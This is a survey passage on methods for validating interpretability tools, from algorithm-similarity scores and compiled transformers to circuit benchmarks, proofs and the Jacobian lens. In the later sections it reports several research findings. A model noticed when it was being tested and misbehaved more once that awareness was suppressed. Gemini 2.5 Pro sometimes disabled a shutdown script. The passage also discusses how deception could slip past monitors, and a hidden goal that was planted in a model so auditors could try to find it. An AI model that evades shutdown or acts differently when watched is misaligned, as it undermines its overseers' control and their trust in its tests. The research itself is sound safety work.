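For most tasks, nobody can list the candidate algorithms, so Sun and Toneva compare networks without them. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks either, so they create more implementations by altering parts of a network that don't matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. If two networks use the same algorithm, their altered copies should be indistinguishable.

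Their procedure, Congruity, compares networks A and B as follows:

1. Find the components of each network that don't affect its performance on the task.
2. Make two variants of A, called $A_1$ and $A_2$, by ablating some of those components. Make $B_1$ and $B_2$ in the same way.
3. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations. The distance between two variants is the error of the best linear maps that predict each one's activations from the other's.
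4. Count one point if $A_1$ is at least as close to $A_2$ as to $B_1$, and one point if $B_1$ is at least as close to $B_2$ as to $A_1$.
5. Repeat this $n$ times, add up the points to get $s$, and compute

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the variants of A and B are thoroughly mixed, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If every variant is closer to variants from its own group, $s/n = 2$ and the score is 0. For example, 19 points in 10 rounds give a score of 0.1.

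The formula can fail if one network's variants are much more varied than the other's. Suppose that A's variants are nearly identical, while B's lie far from one another and somewhat closer to A. The A comparison then earns a point every time and the B comparison never does, so $s/n = 1$ and the score is a perfect 1 for two clearly different groups. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal this. Sun and Toneva's theory contains a related warning. They prove an upper bound on the distance between two algorithms,

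$$d(\text{algorithms}) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d(\text{activations}) + \text{error terms},$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm. If implementations vary a lot, similar activations provide little assurance that the algorithms are similar.

They calibrated the score on their six hand-written list-checking algorithms, using 100 variants of each. The variants had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, so a resemblance between them was unlikely to come from architecture alone. One sorting algorithm checks whether the sorted numbers alternate between odd and even, and one counting algorithm replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers and looks for repeats. Variants of the same algorithm scored high, while the average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting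 algorithms.

The 0.43 is the average over a four-by-four table, which seems to include each algorithm's comparison with itself. If those four entries were all 1, the average between different sorting algorithms would be 0.24. Either way, the score distinguishes broad types of algorithm and gives some indication of how closely two algorithms are related.

Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to GPT-2 and Pythia models, using 10 variants per model and 200 sentences like the one about John and Mary. Scores between the two families averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within families. Sun and Toneva conclude that a researcher could study Pythia-160M in place of Pythia-2.8B on this task.

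That is a promising use, but the test does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the model family. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data as well as their circuits, and either difference could make it hard to map one model's activations onto the other's. A better test would include two models from the same family with different algorithms, or two from different families with the same algorithm. It is also unclear what result to expect. The head that lowers the repeated name in GPT-2 medium resembles Pythia's heads more than GPT-2 small's, and Pythia-160M lacks a class of heads that Pythia-2.8B has. Two comparisons across the families also scored higher than the rest, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

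Congruity also requires knowing beforehand which components matter. For the John and Mary task, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits from earlier work. They stress that the method doesn't need a minimal circuit, only a list of components that are safe to ablate, which is much easier to obtain. But mistakes in the list affect the score. If the list is empty, all of A's variants are identical, as are all of B's, and the score is 0 even for two seeds that learned the same algorithm. If it includes components that the task needs, the variants of each network differ more from one another, and two different algorithms can look alike. Backup heads might be included by mistake, because they seem unimportant until another component fails.

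### Making a fair comparison

A difference between two networks is informative only if the measurement was the same for both:

| Hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Data | different prompts change which components matter, and longer ones can lower the similarity of attention patterns |
| Metric and matching rule | neuron correlation and CKA can rank the same two networks in opposite orders |
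| Dictionary size and design | a larger dictionary splits features, so a feature can look new when only the dictionary has changed |
| Search method and ablation | two search methods can disagree about one network more than one method does about two tasks |
| Seeds | an effect of chance looks like an effect of data, size or architecture |

Controlling for the random seed means training each recipe with several seeds and comparing the differences between recipes with the differences within each one. Using the same seed number for both networks isn't enough, because a shared starting point means little when the architectures differ. Suppose two models trained on different data share 55% of their circuit edges. If two models trained on the same data with different seeds share 90%, the data probably matters. If they share only 57%, chance explains nearly all of the difference.

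The similarity between training runs also depends on the stage of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. Early in training the predictions quickly became more alike, then moved sharply apart. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and never in the smaller ones. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words. Two small models from the same recipe may therefore have different circuits for a rare word because they predict different things, so it makes sense to compare their outputs before looking for a difference in mechanism.

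## Checking the methods on known networks and practical tasks

All these comparisons rely on methods that can be wrong, and in an ordinary network nobody knows how often they are. If a search returns a circuit of 26 heads, there is no list of the correct heads to check it against. A high faithfulness score can't replace such a list, because the score varies with the type of ablation used.

Measuring a method's error rate requires a case with a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations provide one for features, and the list-checking transformers that Sun and Toneva wrote by hand provide one for algorithms. Testing a circuit search requires a transformer in which every component has a known job.

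### Compiling programs into transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. One works on each position separately, as an MLP does, and the other moves information between positions, as an attention head does.

One of their programs computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". It first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not, and then averages the marks up to each position. For "x a c x" the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

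1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the resulting network, one MLP and one head perform the whole computation, so a search that reports any other component has made a mistake. The correct circuit still isn't quite unique, because Miller and colleagues found that whether one edge in such a network belongs to the circuit depends on the kind of ablation.

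Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, so a method could do well on them simply by finding the parts that aren't zero.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks messier by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" network went from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could take, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. Because the compressed network computed the result differently, the program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise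 treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

### Training a network to contain a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used gradient descent to train 86 small transformers, each to implement a circuit chosen beforehand. For 85 of them, the circuit came from a compiled program. For the last, it was a simplified version of the John and Mary circuit.

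Their starting point was an existing method that turns interchange interventions into a training signal. It assigns each part of the chosen circuit to a part of the network, swaps activations in both, and penalises the network when the outputs differ. But this method never touches the remaining parts of the network, which can then interfere. Suppose the circuit should compute $3x + 2$, and the network has three units and computes

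$$n_1 = 3x + 2, \quad n_2 = x, \quad n_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = n_1 + n_2 - n_3.$$

Only $n_1$ is supposed to affect the output. With $x = 1$, swapping in the value of $n_1$ from $x = 4$ gives 14, as it should. But swapping in $n_2$ from the same source changes the output from 5 to 8, so $n_2$ affects the output even though it isn't in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any such change. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example.

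The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than compiled weights are. When the researchers ran ACDC on all three kinds of network and ablated whatever it rejected, the new networks' accuracy also tracked that of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

They then scored circuit searches by AUROC, the probability that a search ranks a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 16 main networks, ACDC did best, EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the nodes ($p \approx 0.0004$). In an earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, the two methods did about equally well.

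Knowing the correct circuit makes this kind of result possible, but the training may have influenced it. Gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because the networks were trained to perfect scores, and that would handicap methods such as plain EAP that rely on a single gradient. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails here won't give faithful results in large models. The small gradients give reason to doubt this, because a method could fail on them and still work in a network with larger gradients.

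The known circuits also have limits as a benchmark. Training makes the nodes outside a circuit constant on the task's inputs but doesn't remove them, so zero-ablating some of them still changes the output. Each network performs only one task, so it has too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs. In 2024, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote about building polysemantic networks with known circuits, which would more closely resemble ordinary trained networks. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues studied how to learn transformer programs through training instead of writing them by hand.

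### A benchmark for circuits

Shared benchmarks use realistic models, but mostly lack known correct answers to check methods against. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides public leaderboards for methods that find circuits and methods that find a particular variable. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include the John and Mary sentences, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Everyone uses the same altered prompts for patching, and the final scores come from test data that competitors can't see.

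Circuit searches usually let the researcher choose the circuit's size, so MIB scores each search over a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR is higher, and therefore better, for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly. CMD is better when it is lower, and it is 0 for circuits that favour the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1, CPR would fall to 1, which is worse, and CMD would fall to 0, which is better. Researchers therefore have to state whether they want to find the components that help the model answer correctly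 or to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.42 for a method that doesn't intervene on the model and 0.75 for random circuits. Circuits made of whole nodes scored poorly because including a node adds all its edges to the circuit's size.

We can infer little from a low CMD score about circuits small enough for a person to read, because circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for 90% of the range the score covers. A search would still score about 0.03 if its circuits recovered none of the model's behavior with up to 2% of the edges and all of it with 5% or more.

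Mueller and colleagues also trained one network of the InterpBench kind, and the methods ranked differently on it. Patching every edge separately, which EAP only approximates, had the best CMD on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. In the network with the known circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, worse than guessing, while plain EAP scored 0.73. The researchers suggest that they ran the exact method on too few examples, and that measuring edges one at a time doesn't predict what happens when many change together. Random edge rankings scored 0.44 on this network instead of 0.5, so a single network is a noisy test. Still, a method can have an excellent faithfulness score in one network and miss the true edges in another, and researchers can detect those misses only when they know the true circuit.

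*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop competition on the benchmark, in which the best method depended on the score used. One team averaged the edge scores from four search methods. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG, but left CMD unchanged. Another team repeated the scoring on resampled data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Its CMD was among the best in most cases, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG.

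### A benchmark for variables

MIB tests the second kind of method with interchange interventions. For example, one hypothesis might be that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47, so if the hypothesis is right, moving only the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The method has to identify which part of the activation to move.

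DAS trains its own directions for this. The alternatives start from units that already exist, such as neurons or SAE features, and learn which of them to swap. These are percentages of swaps that gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continent of a city (Gemma 2 2B) | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| country of a city (Gemma 2 2B) | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
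| position of the right option (Gemma 2 2B) | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| carried digit (Llama 3.1 8B) | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

SAE features scored below plain neurons in every such average that Mueller and colleagues report for both. This is evidence against SAEs, which were meant to provide better units than neurons. But the comparison covered only published, general-purpose dictionaries and variables that someone had already named, so it's still an open question whether SAEs help find variables nobody has thought of.

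The weak results for the carried digit are hard to interpret without knowing how the models add. In Gemma 2 2B, no method did better than chance. The methods may have failed, or the model may store the carry in a non-linear form or not carry at all. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found base-10 addition in Llama 3.1 8B, but that doesn't settle how Gemma adds. The benchmark also leaves out every example that the model gets wrong, so it doesn't test whether a variable explains the model's errors.

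The one team that entered this part of the competition beat DAS by passing activations through a non-linear function. On cities in Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was 84% for continents and 70% for countries, compared with 75% and 58% for DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive map may itself have learned the variable, a problem that Sutter and colleagues proved for unrestricted maps. A simple version did about as well as a more expressive one, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Running both on a network with random weights would be a better check.

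### Proofs that an explanation shortens

A third test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. It then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

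One proof is to have a computer try all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which requires no understanding of the network. Any shorter proof has to skip some inputs, which is only safe if one knows something about how the network works.

The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one below it, and copies what it attends to. Because a head outputs a weighted average, it's roughly true that if no single smaller number can cause a wrong answer, a mixture of them can't either. The proof can then skip inputs with four different numbers, so the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Shorter proofs also use the head's greater attention to larger numbers to treat many small ones as a single case.

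| What the proof uses | Average accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, it tries every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| how the network's paths combine | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| the preference for larger numbers as well | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
| the same, plus which quantities hardly vary | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The proofs in the last two rows take about the same work, and the extra knowledge doubles the guarantee. The quality of the explanation also mattered. Some proofs treat the head's preference as depending only on size. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee was tighter for networks where this was closer to true.

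The test is strict because a proof must assume the worst possible values for everything the explanation leaves out, whereas an ablation replaces them with typical values. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer ahead by 5. If one unexplained part can change that lead by at most 3, the right answer stays ahead. With two such parts, the lead could change by as much as 6, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer, even if the two changes always cancel in practice.

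Such errors accumulate with every multiplication and every layer, which Gross and colleagues see as the main obstacle. They suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors don't accumulate, in which case no explanation would help. They suggest requiring only that a result typically holds, which would give up the guarantee.

This method would be hard to apply to language models. A proof that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size would have to cover about $10^{14}$ combinations for GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens, even before accounting for its 12 layers and its MLPs. It also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "an honest reply". *Evaluating Explanations* still recommends the approach for grading any explanation, however it was found, because the bound measures accuracy and the proof's length measures simplicity.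 A short proof with a tight bound doesn't show that the explanation is the only one, since a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

### Beating simple methods on a task that matters

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now starts by asking whether an explanation is useful, whereas known networks, benchmarks and proofs all test whether it is correct. In a talk on 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the full argument and proposes that every project should have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks some larger safety goal.

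The team's experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The error fell, but nobody knew how useful that was. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected a probe built from a few SAE features to work better on new kinds of data because people could interpret it, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget a subject. The team made SAEs a lower priority, though it still considers them a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for that instead.

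Its leading example of success comes from Anthropic. On the company's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but the model had become good at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector.

Sometimes the best method is to read a model's written reasoning and change its prompt, without looking inside the model. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it.

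Success on a proxy can also mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score very highly on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

Critics object to the incentives. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability work has overhead that competing black-box methods don't, so only projects that beat a baseline survive, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post added that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The DeepMind team partly agrees and wants some of the field to keep doing basic science, but it thinks the next researcher is more likely to persist too long with an intriguing idea than to give up too early.

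Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on test awareness, takes a similar approach but is guided more by curiosity. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team picks an interesting question or behaviour and explores it with features, probes and steering until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the final result, but not particularly helpful during the research.

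### The Jacobian lens

One recent tool has faced both kinds of test. Researchers have long used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at a middle layer and converts it into word scores as if it were the final layer. This works badly if the middle layers represent a word differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens, from the research behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), first estimates how later layers will transform the activation. In the notation of *jspace-lenses*, an outside replication, it computes

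$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where the average runs over many prompts, positions $t$, and the same or later positions $t'$. $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. Suppose layer 10 represents "Italy" as $(1, 0)$, and later layers move it to $(0, 1)$, where $W_U$ expects it. The logit lens reads $(1, 0)$ as some other word. The Jacobian lens moves it to $(0, 1)$ first and reads "Italy".

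One can test such a lens on problems with an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. For example, the answer to "The capital of the country shaped like a boot is" is "Rome", and the unwritten step is "Italy", which a good lens should show somewhere in the middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that their J++ lens shows such steps more reliably than the original lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate $J_\ell$ for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy ones.

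This suggests part of what a method should find in an ordinary model, but it relies on a guess about how the model solves the problem. If the model has memorised that "boot" and "capital" go with "Rome", it has no intermediate "Italy" to find. The model may also represent "Italy" by association without using it to produce the answer, so a test should also replace that representation with the one for "France" and check whether the model says "Paris".

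*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an independent comparison, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and that more data didn't help. These are old and very small models, and the J-lens may need larger ones. Even so, anyone who uses it should also run the logit lens, which takes almost no extra work. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, is favourable but predicts that the J-lens will have limited practical use, for example in suggesting hypotheses when an audit finds odd behaviour. A wrong reading would do little harm there, because someone will test the hypothesis anyway.

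### Useful and false, true and useless

Some tools translate a model's activations into text so that people can monitor its reasoning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the text, and that the text can describe thoughts the model never had. Such a monitor could still be useful if its false reports happened to correlate with bad behaviour in the cases people tested. The vector for test awareness raises a similar problem. If subtracting it also directly weakened the model's good behaviour, the rate would rise for reasons other than reduced test awareness, so the 8% figure needs to be compared with the results of subtracting other vectors of the same size. A false account does harm only when a new model or a new kind of misbehaviour breaks the correlation, but those are the cases safety monitors are for.

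An explanation can also be well supported but have no practical use. One example is Gross and colleagues' explanation of how 151 transformers pick the largest of four numbers, which is about as well supported as any in the field. They also judged that their proofs didn't lead to new kinds of insight.

Some tests check both whether a method's findings are true and whether they are useful. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a language model and asked other researchers, who didn't know what it was, to find it. The right answer is known, as in a compiled network, but the model is a real one and auditors need the skill being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts this as a proxy task for understanding. The test shares a weakness with InterpBench, because a goal planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by itself during training.
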